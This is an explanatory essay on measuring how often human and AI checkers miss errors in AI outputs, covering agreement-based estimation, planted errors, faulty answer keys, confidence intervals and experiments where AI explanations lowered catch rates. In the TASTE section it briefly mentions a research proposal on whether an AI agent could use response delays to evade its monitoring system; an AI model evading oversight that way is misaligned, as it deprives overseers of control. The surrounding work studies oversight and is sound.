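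*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed 46 cases in which AI models disagreed with human labels and found that many of the labels were wrong. It acknowledges that the labels might also be wrong where the models agreed with them, but speculates that this happens very rarely, if at all. That may be true, but a review of disagreements can't confirm it.

*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) treats agreement more cautiously. When three AI models unanimously contradicted the official answer to a question about an image, the researchers flagged the question for human review rather than assuming the models were right. This caution was justified because when two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with about 26% by chance.

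### Estimating accuracy without knowing the answers

Researchers can estimate how accurate checkers are from their verdicts alone. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known method in 1979. A simplified version with three checkers shows how it can work.

Suppose Maya, Tom and a colleague, Nadia, make independent mistakes, and each is as accurate on wrong outputs as on correct ones. If *m* is the share of Maya's verdicts that are right and *t* is the share of Tom's, the probability that both are right or both are wrong, and so agree, is *mt* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *t*). Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives (2*m* − 1)(2*t* − 1).

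Now suppose Maya and Tom agree on 86% of outputs, Maya and Nadia on 77%, and Tom and Nadia on 74%. Doubling each figure and subtracting 1 gives 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. If we multiply the two numbers that involve Maya and divide by the third, Tom's and Nadia's accuracy cancel out:

(2*m* − 1)² = 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81.

So 2*m* − 1 is 0.9, and Maya is right 95% of the time. The same calculation gives 90% for Tom and 80% for Nadia, without anyone looking up the answers. We have to assume that the checkers are usually right, because three people who were right 5%, 10% and 20% of the time would agree just as often.

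Dawid and Skene's full method lets each checker have one error rate on wrong outputs and another on correct ones. It can start by treating the majority verdict as correct and scoring each checker against it. It then recalculates how likely each output is to be wrong, giving more weight to the checkers who scored well, and repeats the scoring and recalculation until the estimates settle. This can work well with several checkers and enough outputs, as long as the checkers' errors are independent once we know whether an output is wrong.

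Shared errors break that assumption, and the method then overrates the people who share them. Suppose Nadia also checks the original 100 outputs, 20 of which are wrong. She rejects the six outputs that Maya and Tom both reject, plus one wrong output that they both accept. All three reject the same six outputs, each rejects one that the other two accept, and all three accept the other 91.

| | Estimate from the verdicts | Truth |
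|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 6 | 20 |
| Each checker's catch rate | 100% | 25% |
| Each checker's false rejection rate | 1.1% | 2.5% |

The estimates fit the verdicts almost perfectly. If errors are independent, the simplest explanation of the six unanimous rejections is that all three checkers caught six wrong outputs. The three lone rejections then look like false alarms, although each correctly flagged an error that the other two checkers missed. The 13 wrong outputs that all three accepted count as correct.

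A more elaborate model can allow for shared errors, but it has to assume something about how common they are. The verdicts alone can't show this, because a wrong output that everybody accepts leaves the same record as a correct one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* recommends using a small set of examples with trusted answers to estimate accuracy and find shared mistakes. Even ten known errors, natural or planted, would almost certainly show that Maya's catch rate is far below 100%.

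## Measuring error rates against known answers

Researchers can measure how many errors people miss by giving them outputs whose correct answers are already known, withholding those answers, and comparing people's verdicts with them. Ten known errors can expose a very poor checker, but estimating the rate of missed errors takes a larger and more careful test. It is hard to find suitable outputs and to be sure of the answers.

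### A measurement, step by step

A law firm that wants to measure how well its lawyers check citations in AI-drafted briefs should start with citations from its own recent drafts, since an easier or more unusual set could give quite different results. If only 1% of those citations are wrong, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten errors. The firm can add more errors, either real ones from older drafts or planted ones, but people tend to catch a larger share of errors when errors are common, so the measured catch rate may be too high.

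Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, faced a similar choice when they compared human and AI judgment. They reviewed more than forty benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and kept eight, with 3,957 questions in all. They wanted realistic tasks and reference answers that were at least 90% accurate, and they required a screening model to score below 70%, which left plenty of AI errors for people to correct. That suits a study of errors but makes the questions harder for AI than much everyday work.

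Next, the firm determines the correct answers before any lawyer sees the batch. Someone looks up each citation, reads the relevant passage and records whether it supports the brief. Anyone who does this afterwards may be influenced by the lawyers' verdicts. Each lawyer then checks the citations alone, in random order, with their usual tools and deadlines. The layout should not reveal which citations contain errors.

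For every citation, the firm records the verdict, the lawyer's confidence and the time taken. Shi and colleagues recorded confidence on a five-point scale from "not at all confident" to "completely confident". This scale can show whether people are more confident when they are right, but not whether they are overconfident, because "completely confident" doesn't correspond to any particular share of right verdicts. A percentage can show both. The time helps to distinguish a failed check from no check, since a lawyer who accepts a citation after three seconds can't have read the judgment.

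Finally, the firm calculates the catch rate from the wrong citations and the false rejection rate from the correct ones. Shi and colleagues similarly report people's accuracy separately for questions a model got right and questions it got wrong. Help from AI can raise accuracy on the first group and lower it on the second, as it did in their study.

If the firm added errors to the test, the residual error rate needs an adjustment. Say the test has 100 wrong citations and 300 correct ones, and a lawyer accepts 60 of the wrong ones and 294 of the correct ones. In the test, 17% of the accepted citations are wrong. At work, where 1% of citations are wrong before the lawyer checks them, the same catch rate and false rejection rate would give a residual error rate of about 0.6%.

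### Confident mistakes and shared mistakes

Suppose the checker in the earlier example, who accepts 60 of 100 wrong outputs and 880 of 900 correct ones, is at least 90% confident in most of these acceptances.

| | Wrong outputs | Correct outputs | Share that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, at least 90% sure | 45 | 800 | 5.3% |
| Accepted, less sure | 15 | 80 | 15.8% |
| Rejected | 40 | 20 | 66.7% |

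Only 5.3% of the confident acceptances are wrong, so the checker is not overconfident about them. Yet the checker accepted 45% of all the wrong outputs with high confidence. The two figures differ because most of the outputs were right before anyone checked them. Someone who receives a confident approval needs the 5.3% figure. An employer deciding whether to have a colleague recheck the doubtful acceptances needs the 45% figure, because that colleague would see 95 outputs and could find at most 15 of the 60 missed errors. The employer should choose the cut-off for high confidence, here 90%, before seeing the results, to avoid the temptation to pick a flattering one.

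Measuring shared errors requires at least two people to check the same wrong outputs. If Maya and Tom each miss 24 of 60 errors, or 40%, they would both miss about 16% of them if their misses were independent. If they both miss the same 18, or 30%, the excess is 14 percentage points. This calculation should leave out correct outputs, because including them would exaggerate the link between Maya's and Tom's errors. Shi and colleagues use a measure of this kind, *excess joint error*, to see how far people's mistakes overlap with an AI model's.

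With ten checkers, the firm can count how many people miss each error. If each checker had a 40% chance of missing any error, independently of the others, nine or more would miss a given error less than 0.2% of the time. Finding 15 such errors among 60 would be strong evidence that nearly everybody tends to miss certain errors.

An error rate alone would not show why checkers go wrong. To test one suspected rule of thumb, such as trusting any claim that has a citation, a firm could write each false claim in two versions, with and without an irrelevant citation, and show each checker only one. A higher miss rate for the version with the citation would show that the citation misleads people. Repeating the test on true claims, with and without a relevant citation, would show whether the rule also keeps checkers from rejecting good work.

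### Tests and proofs as ground truth

Developers often run code on test cases to decide whether it is correct. Tests are quick, and their results don't depend on how well the code reads, but they cover only some of the possible inputs. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an auditor wrote new tests for AI-written code changes that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming problems that OpenAI had stopped using earlier that year. The reference solution, a fix written by a human, had to pass each new test. Of the AI-written changes, 26.8% failed the new tests. If a firm had used the original tests as ground truth, it would have recorded a false rejection whenever a reviewer rejected one of these faulty changes.

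Tests can also fail correct code, so a checker who rightly accepted it would be counted as wrong. Of the 138 problems OpenAI audited, 35.5% had tests that required particular implementation details, and 18.8% had tests for features the problem didn't specify. One problem described a single bug in a root-finding function, but its tests came from a fix for three bugs.

Adding tests to catch more faulty code can make this second problem worse. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a team that strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified and then rejected 2,184 of 11,041 code changes that had passed before. The team's paper, *SWE-ABS* (2026), examined 100 of the rejected changes and attributed 47% to faulty logic and 35% to incomplete fixes. But the team also found new tests tied to the reference solution in 53 of the 500 problems, and revised or removed them before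 reporting its main results. *SWE-ABS* calls this a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* points out that the figure is the share of problems with an unfair test, not the share of correct changes that the tests rejected.

A formal proof shows that a program or theorem meets a precise statement for every input, and a computer can verify each step. The remaining risk is that the statement is wrong. Epoch AI assembled 68 open mathematical problems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It had AI translate 18 of them and warned that the translations might still contain mistakes. Similarly, a payroll program could have a valid proof that it follows last year's tax table and still calculate this year's taxes incorrectly.

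*SWE-Proof* suggests that formality matters. The new tests lowered AI agents' pass rate by 27.0 percentage points when the agents wrote their own specifications in structured English, but by 0.1 points when they wrote formal specifications. Both figures still depend on treating the human fix as the standard, and a diagnosis or a quotation usually has no formal statement to prove.

### Later events and expert panels

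Later events show whether some outputs were right, as when a biopsy confirms a diagnosis or a forecast comes true. This evidence is convincing because nobody involved in the check controls it, but it can take years to arrive and mostly covers outputs that people acted on. If a bank rejects an AI system's recommendation to lend, it never learns whether the borrower would have repaid. Acting on an output can also change the outcome. A correct warning that a patient will deteriorate may look like a false alarm if the treatment it prompted works. Errors that nobody notices, like most of those in Rosenbaum's book before a reporter called, don't produce an event to record.

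When researchers can't find the right answer by running a test, writing a proof or waiting for an outcome, they often ask experts, ideally without a time limit. In *ATBench* (2026), a collection of 1,000 records of AI agents at work, two reviewers examined each record and its labels, and a third settled disagreements. They changed only five of the labels that called a record safe or unsafe, but 165 of the finer labels that gave the source of the risk, the type of failure and the harm in unsafe records. If each of the 500 records then labelled unsafe had all three finer labels, they changed 11% of those labels.

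The simple labels were apparently much more reliable than the detailed ones. However, the reviewers belonged to the research team and could see the existing labels, so they may have accepted some wrong ones, as checkers of AI outputs do. A stricter panel would write its own verdicts before seeing the labels. Even then, experts with unlimited time will miss an error if none of them knows the fact that exposes it.

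### Planted errors

A tester who plants an error in an AI output knows exactly where the output is wrong. Leigh Coney, a consultant whose advice appears in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, suggests that companies periodically insert errors into AI outputs, record whether reviewers find them and share the results anonymously with the team. He also suggests asking reviewers how confident they are before and after they verify an output. A company that plants errors needs to keep a list of them and have someone remove any that reviewers miss, or it may send them to customers.

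Crudely edited errors can stand out from the surrounding text. To avoid this in a test of AI judges, Selvam and Ghosh (2026, *Eval-Pair Matrix*) altered the sources instead of the answers. For example, one set of passages reported that attendance in the US women's basketball league had risen 48% in Caitlin Clark's first season. An AI model rewrote every passage that mentioned the figure to say 35%. Other models then answered questions from the altered passages, so the false figure appeared in the same polished prose as everything else. Judges compared these answers with the originals.

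Planting a source did not always produce an error. Only about half of the answers stated the false claim on its own, so the researchers had to check each answer for it. Judges flagged 84.6% of the answers that gave only the false value, but 66.7% of those that gave both the false and the true one.

The judges also flagged some answers without the planted claim, which looked like false alarms. Selvam and Ghosh had people review 25 of these cases, and none proved to be a false alarm. They were other real errors, mistakes in the researchers' labels or unclear cases. Planting an error in one place therefore doesn't show whether the rest is correct. A firm can estimate a catch rate from planted errors alone, but to estimate the false rejection rate, it also needs outputs that someone has verified.

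There is little direct evidence on whether people miss planted errors as often as natural ones. The mix of planted errors could greatly affect the measured catch rate. Suppose a law firm tests its lawyers with a brief that cites 30 invented cases and misinterprets 10 real ones. The lawyers catch 27 of the invented cases but only one misinterpretation, or 70% of the errors overall. If 80% of the errors in the firm's real drafts are misinterpretations, the lawyers would catch only about 26% of the errors in those drafts (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%). The firm can correct for this by reporting a rate for each type of error, provided it knows what types occur. Planting mistakes found in old drafts helps, but it leaves out the mistakes that nobody has found.

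### Sampling error

The lawyers in that example missed 12 of 40 planted errors, or 30%. Another 40 errors of the same kinds might have given 20% or 40%. A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that, over many repeated tests, contains the true rate about 95% of the time. One standard method, the Wilson interval, includes every possible rate *r* that satisfies

|observed rate − *r*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*) / *n*),

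where *n* is the number of errors. With 12 misses out of 40, the range is about 18% to 45%. The firm can rule out a false acceptance rate of 5%, but it can't tell whether its lawyers miss a fifth of errors or two-fifths.

A perfect score also leaves the true error rate uncertain. A checker who misses 5% of errors has a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of catching all 60 in a test, so missing none of 60 is just compatible with a false acceptance rate near 5%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on that rate after no misses in *n* attempts is 3/*n*.

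Narrowing the range around a 30% false acceptance rate to about five points either way takes some 320 errors. If a new procedure lowers the rate to 20%, the firm needs about 290 errors under each procedure to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

When ten lawyers check the same 40 errors, they produce 400 verdicts, but these carry less information than 400 independent verdicts if the lawyers miss the same errors. If their verdicts have an average correlation of 0.3, the formula for the effective number of judges gives 400 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 108 independent verdicts. This widens the margin of error from four and a half percentage points either way to nearly nine. Selvam and Ghosh allowed for this overlap by resampling whole source records, along with every answer and verdict that came from them.

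### Audits that look mostly at rejected outputs

A firm can audit verdicts its checkers have already given instead of setting a test. It may examine every rejection, because each one has already caused a dispute or a rewrite, but only a few acceptances, because there are so many. If it then calculates the catch rate by pooling everything it examined, the rate will look far too high.

In the 1,000-output batch, the checker rejected 60 outputs and accepted 940. Suppose the firm audits all 60 rejections and a random tenth of the acceptances. It finds the 40 errors the checker caught and, on average, six that the checker missed.

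| | Found in the audit | Weight | Estimate for the whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| False rejections | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| False acceptances | 6 | 10 | 60 |
| Correct acceptances | 88 | 10 | 880 |
| Catch rate | 87% | | 40% |
| False rejection rate | 18.5% | | 2.2% |

Without weights, the catch rate is 40 out of 46, or 87%. But each audited acceptance represents ten acceptances, so the six missed errors represent about 60, and the catch rate is 40 out of 100. The same weights lower the false rejection rate from 18.5% to its true value of 2.2%. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes described this bias in 1983 for medical tests, where doctors are more likely to order a definitive examination for patients who test positive.

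Weighting removes the bias but not the sampling error. Six errors in 94 audited acceptances are compatible with about 28 to 124 errors in the full 940, which puts the catch rate between 24% and 59%. The firm has already audited every rejection, but it could narrow the range by auditing more acceptances. The weights also depend on the audited acceptances being chosen at random. If the auditor picked acceptances that looked suspicious, the firm would not know how many others each one represents.

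OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified examined only problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. This works well for finding tests that reject correct code, because models keep failing them, but poorly for finding tests that accept faulty code, because models pass those easily. *SWE-Proof* found tests that accept faulty code by starting with the code that had passed.

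After that audit, OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter picked out 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 (27.4%) to be broken, while software engineers reviewing the tasks separately judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. The engineers found low-coverage tests, which can pass incomplete work, to be the most common issue in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Neither group gave the other 445 tasks the same review, so neither figure includes any broken tasks that the filter missed.

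*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) looked for faulty official answers to cybersecurity questions by flagging questions on which at least half of the AI models chose the same supposedly wrong option. An AI verifier with access to authoritative sources then found that 23.8% of the checked questions had a wrong official answer. The paper does not apply that figure to the full benchmarks, because the questions were selected this way.

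### Mistakes in the answer key

Researchers often take ground truth from an existing answer key, and many keys contain errors. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, went through expert peer review before release. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about one problem in 20. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* announced an update that addressed errors in 42% of problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

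Bad luck in sampling is an unlikely explanation. If 42% of the problems had been faulty, the chance of finding at most one faulty problem in a random sample of just 20 would have been less than one in a thousand. Either the second reviewers missed most of the errors, or problems added later were much worse, or the 2026 audit counted flaws that the earlier one had let pass. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". AI models scored higher on the corrected version, but their ranking stayed similar.

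A less faulty key can also ruin a measurement of checkers. Suppose a key mislabels 5% of the outputs in our batch of 1,000, marking 45 of the 900 correct ones as wrong and five of the 100 wrong ones as correct. A checker who never makes a mistake would reject 95 of the 140 outputs that the key marks as wrong, so their catch rate would appear to be only 68%. Because wrong outputs are rare, mislabelling even a small share of the correct ones makes the measured catch rate much lower.

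A faulty answer key can also reward people or models for repeating its mistakes. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong in a widely used collection of scanned documents sorted by type. Someone who identified every document correctly would score about 89.5%, so a model that scores 98.8% must be reproducing most of the wrong labels in the test set.

Hard questions are especially likely to have wrong answers in the key, because a wrong key marks correct answers as errors and so makes a question look hard. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates from human labels that 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that AI systems find difficult, have no correct label. The ground truth therefore most needs rechecking for outputs that nearly every checker seems to get wrong. AI auditors may not be enough for this, since two AI judges together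 found only about two-thirds of the wrong labels that a human annotator identified in one part of ImageNet-Hard, and almost none of those in ImageNet-A, a separate benchmark.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a different clue. On most questions, stronger models are more likely to match the official answer. When they are less likely to match it, the official answer may be wrong. Of the 200 questions the method rated most suspicious, 95% were mislabelled. A correctly labelled question that misleads strong models would produce the same pattern, so someone still has to look up the answer. The paper adds that developers often copy labels, including the wrong ones, from old benchmarks into new ones.

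A firm can apply the same caution to its own answer key by rechecking the outputs where its best lawyers disagree with the key. It should also recheck a random sample of the outputs where they agree with it. Otherwise the firm will correct only the mistakes its lawyers noticed, and that alone will raise their measured performance.

### When experts disagree about the right answer

Some outputs can't be checked against a known answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge research proposals in AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing harm. One proposal was to measure whether an AI agent could use clues such as response delays to evade the system monitoring it. Nobody knew which proposals would lead to good research, so the researchers used the preferences of experienced people as ground truth.

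An AI model wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four people assessed each proposal alone, then discussed it in two pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often one person's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two people in the other pair.

Researchers' preferences matched outsiders' views 53% of the time before discussion, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and 49% of the time after it. The rate rose to 68% only for preferences that people still held with strong confidence, which left 65 comparisons. So discussion did not bring researchers in general closer to outsiders' views, although it may have helped the confident ones correct misunderstandings.

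The final benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with that researcher's preference 77% of the time, while the best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time. The 77% estimate combines scores that different people may have given to the two proposals. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. With only 92 pairs, the models' results are uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, and some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs.

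The 77% is a rate of agreement, although the paper calls it an estimate of researchers' accuracy. According to the recorded discussions, one researcher had misread the proposal in 17% of the disagreements, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. A longer review could settle many of these. Another 23% were about predictions, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, and only doing the research could settle those. The remaining cause reported here, weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently, accounted for 21%. If two people value different things, there may be no ground truth, and calling either of them wrong would be a mistake.

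The researchers also had only 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals and 60 minutes to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal in total. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion. More time would probably have reduced misreadings, but not differences in values.

Selecting preferences that people hold confidently and agree on can also favour shared mistakes. On Koriat's misleading questions, most people chose the wrong answer, and they were more confident than those who chose the right one. If safety researchers share a mistaken preference, say for a fashionable method, the pairs decided by that preference are especially likely to be selected. A model could then score well by learning the preference. Similarly, when Baig and colleagues gave models examples of the researchers' choices, the models often relied on simple rules,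 such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked.

### When the key contains the same rule of thumb

An answer key can hide the errors a test is meant to find if its writers share a heuristic with the people being tested. Suppose 100 of 1,000 research claims are false, and 40 of the false ones cite an impressive but irrelevant study. The experts who write the key all trust claims with impressive citations, so they mark these 40 as true. They correctly mark the other 60 as false. A firm then uses the key to test Ben, who also trusts such citations, and Anna, who opens the cited studies. Neither rejects a true claim.

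| | Ben | Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Caught among the 60 other false claims | 45 | 45 |
| Caught among the 40 with impressive citations | 0 | 30 |
| True catch rate | 45% | 75% |
| Catch rate according to the key | 75% | 75% |
| False rejections according to the key | 0 | 30 |

According to the key, Anna catches no more errors than Ben and wrongly rejects 30 good claims. The firm might even train her to stop rejecting them. Adding more experts with the same habit would not help.

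The firm could avoid this by having someone open every cited study and record the sentence that supports the claim, so that an impressive title isn't enough to pass the check. Research proposals have no such sentence to find, so the firm could instead remove the control group from a sound proposal and see whether reviewers lower their scores, which would show whether they notice that particular flaw. But people tend to plant flaws they would notice themselves, so if they share a heuristic with the reviewers, they may not think to plant the flaws it leads both groups to miss.

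## Which changes to the checking procedure reduce errors

Each explanation for missed errors suggests a different remedy. If people stop looking too soon, a longer search should find more errors. If they are too sure of themselves, giving them a reason to doubt their judgment should make them recheck the evidence. If they share a misleading rule of thumb, changing the method of checking should help more than adding a second person who uses the same method.

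A test of any change to the checking procedure needs to measure both the share of errors people catch and the share of correct outputs they reject, because people can catch more errors by rejecting more outputs overall.

### A longer search or better evidence

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) varied what people could look at while checking. Each of the 162 participants judged 15 answers that an AI system had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it recommended. The researchers made about 30% of the answers wrong by asking the model for plausible false ones and editing them to match the style of the true ones.

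The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first could read the whole article. The second saw three paragraphs from it, which a search program had picked because their wording resembled the answer. The third saw an explanation from an AI model prompted to justify the answer, though its output sometimes included objections to a wrong answer.

| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
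|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per right verdict | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Right verdicts | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Catch rate | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| False rejection rate | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Residual error rate | 11% | 9% | 21% |

(The last three rows follow from the two above them if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.)

People who read the explanation caught roughly half as many errors as people who did not. The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or confidence, so neither measure revealed the problem.

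These results seem to depend on whether people were reading the source or an argument about it. The length of the search can't explain them, because people with three paragraphs decided faster than people with the whole article and caught at least as many errors. Irons and colleagues also excluded articles for which participants had hardly opened the material, so most of the misses came from people who had looked at something.

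People shown the paragraphs also rejected more correct answers than people shown the whole article, possibly because the paragraphs didn't contain enough to confirm them. In a batch of 1,000 outputs with 50 errors, the same rates would mean people with the paragraphs caught about 40 errors and wrongly rejected 151 correct outputs, while people with the whole article caught 37 and wrongly rejected 87. Each extra error caught would therefore come with about 18 extra false rejections. That is worthwhile if a missed error wastes ten hours and a false rejection wastes ten minutes, but not if both waste about the same amount of time. For answers that summarised or listed several points, people with the whole article were the most accurate, although only their lead over the explanation group was significant.

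An older fact-checking experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), supports the same conclusion. On claims that ChatGPT had explained wrongly, people who read retrieved passages were right 54% of the time, close to the baseline of 49%. People who read ChatGPT's explanations relied on them too much. Some said the explanation had convinced them because it quoted the passages, even when the quotation or reasoning was wrong.

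### When the AI suggests answers

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of AI help by collecting 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether a chatbot was being deceptive or whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. Three people answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's answer.

In one condition, people had no help. In another, Anthropic's model Sonnet gave its top three answers, each with a short rationale. The researchers shuffled the answers and hid the model's confidence in each, so that people would not just pick the one it ranked highest.

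The third condition used *iterative subtask delegation*, in which Google's model Gemini split each question into smaller ones. It answered each part several times and used agreement among its answers as a measure of confidence. It then filled in the high-confidence parts, left the rest to the person, and combined everything into a final answer for the person to review.

| Share of committees' answers that were right | Without help | With help |
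|---|---|---|
| Sonnet's suggested answers, all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Questions Sonnet got right | about 76% | about 84% |
| Gemini's subtasks, all questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Questions Gemini got right | about 78% | about 89% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed. Committees with help corrected far fewer of the models' errors, but they also replaced fewer of the models' right answers with wrong ones. If we treat these as a catch rate and a false rejection rate, both fell, as they did with the explanations that Irons and colleagues tested. The comparison is only approximate, because most of these people were answering questions rather than accepting or rejecting an output.

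Committees working without help wrongly accepted 10.3% of a set of detailed, unsafe plans. They wrongly accepted 18.8% with Sonnet's suggestions and 15.1% with Gemini's subtasks, though their accuracy on safe plans improved.

Offering alternatives was meant to help people notice when the model's first choice was wrong. When that choice was wrong but another answer on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time on a test of deception and 16% on a test of emotional intelligence. They couldn't see the model's ranking, so they were not just following it. Apparently, the wrong answer that the model ranked first was also the one that appealed most to them.

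The subtasks often left people with little to do, so they were again reviewing an AI system's answers, in smaller pieces. On questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, and in 86.5% of sessions it left no part blank.

The effects also varied greatly by topic. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on a test of bias and fairness, but Sonnet's suggestions lowered it by 26.3 points on factual questions, where the assistant could not search the web.

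Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They recruited people for each condition separately and have no record of assigning them at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Each kind of help also came from a different model, so it is impossible to say which method was better. The right and wrong answers in the table are the ones the models gave on their own, and people may have seen different ones. Irons and colleagues used random assignment in their experiment, which makes it more likely that the help itself caused some of the missed errors.

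### The cost of objecting, and warnings

Many forms let a checker accept an output with one click but ask for a correction if the checker rejects it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025; published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2026) tested the effect of requiring a correction. The study showed 2,784 people ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted. To reject a figure, half of the participants only had to mark it as incorrect, while the other half also had to type the right one.

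People who had to type a correction accepted more of the wrong figures but rejected fewer of the correct ones. Overall, they were right 68% of the time, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in an analysis that controlled for age, attitudes and other characteristics.

The effort of typing seems to have made people want more evidence before they objected. This is a problem where a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the outputs and another correct those the first group rejects, which would make accepting and rejecting equally easy.

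Paying a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. Neither did making the first three figures all correct or all wrong, though this might have been expected to make people trusting or suspicious.

The time people took only weakly supports the idea that a longer search helps. In the fuller analysis, slower participants caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. The simple correlation between time and accuracy was almost zero. Nobody made participants slow down, so the slower ones may just have been more careful people.

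A warning is easier to introduce than a new form, but it does not always make people check more. Scientific American describes a study in which researchers at Boston University told students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. The students then used it for related tasks. Those warned about summaries were significantly more likely to verify them, but the warning about mathematics had no significant effect. Some students said they already trusted ChatGPT's mathematics, and some said the time limit left little room for checking.

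These results concern whether students checked, not whether they found the errors. A warning may help people who would otherwise skip the check, but it doesn't show them where a particular answer is wrong. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people, in which a general warning lowered trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading article. Debunking the article's claims reduced it significantly, but only the warning and debunking together removed it entirely.

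### Looking for reasons to be wrong

People can also be asked to doubt their own answer. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suspected that people become overconfident because they think mainly of evidence for the answer they have chosen. The researchers gave volunteers two-choice general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome.

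In the first experiment, people answered ten questions normally. For another ten, they first listed every reason they could think of for and against each answer and rated the strength of each reason. In the second experiment, people chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one against it, or one of each.

| What people wrote | Overconfidence without reasons | Overconfidence with reasons |
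|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both answers | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| One supporting reason | 9.8 points | 9.4 points |
| One contradicting reason | 7.4 points | 5.2 points |
| One reason of each kind | 6.7 points | 5.7 points |

In the second experiment, only the people who wrote a contradicting reason became significantly better calibrated. Writing a supporting reason also takes effort, so effort alone can't explain the improvement. Koriat and colleagues think people come up with supporting reasons anyway, which would explain why asking for one didn't significantly improve calibration.

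Asking people for one supporting and one contradicting reason surprisingly failed. Their contradicting reasons were often just qualifications of the supporting ones. A form with boxes for "reasons to accept" and "reasons to reject" could easily have the same problem. Even people asked only for a contradicting reason found it hard to write one, and the researchers excluded 11 of 66 participants because they wrote mostly supporting reasons.

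Writing reasons did not significantly raise the share of right answers in either experiment. It mainly made people less sure, so in a real check it would help only if their doubt led them to open the source or ask someone else. The experiments involved no AI outputs, and we can't calculate a catch rate or a false rejection rate from them.

Feedback can also reduce overconfidence, but the benefit may be narrow. Koriat and colleagues describe a training programme in which people answered 200 questions in each of 11 sessions and were then told how well calibrated they had been. Almost all the improvement came after the first session, and it did not carry over to questions with different content, so people had probably learned to report lower confidence.

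Feedback on individual answers looks more useful. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, feedback after each puzzle, combined with payment for right answers, led people to catch more of the AI's wrong answers and reject slightly fewer of its correct ones. Few other changes have improved both. Most workplaces can't give this feedback because nobody knows the right answers, but they could provide some of it by using planted errors and outputs that someone has verified.

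### Judging first, checklists and AI critics

People checking an AI's answer could give their own verdict before they see it, in case the answer draws them towards it. Shi and colleagues recommend testing this. It would at least preserve a judgement that the AI had not influenced, but people may abandon that judgement as soon as the AI disagrees, as they usually did in the simulated drone experiment.

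Rosset and colleagues used the same order with an AI verifier that could add useful information. Annotators judged AI agents' work on websites, then read the verifier's reasons and could change their judgments. They moved towards the verifier's view but didn't accept all its verdicts. The verifier rejected 62% of the runs they first called successful, and 35% of the runs they still called successful after reading its reasons.

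This measures agreement with an AI system rather than accuracy, and no comparison group saw the verifier's reasons before judging, so the study doesn't show that judging first helped. But unlike the explanations that misled people in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, the verifier's reasons could identify a failure that annotators could check for themselves, such as a cheaper car further down the page.

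A verifier that catches many failures can also reject good work. Judged against human labels on two sets of runs, the verifier caught 99% and 92% of failures, but its false rejection rates were 32% and 31%. Some of those false rejections may have been real failures that the human labelers missed. Even so, a checker who accepted every rejection might discard a good deal of sound work.

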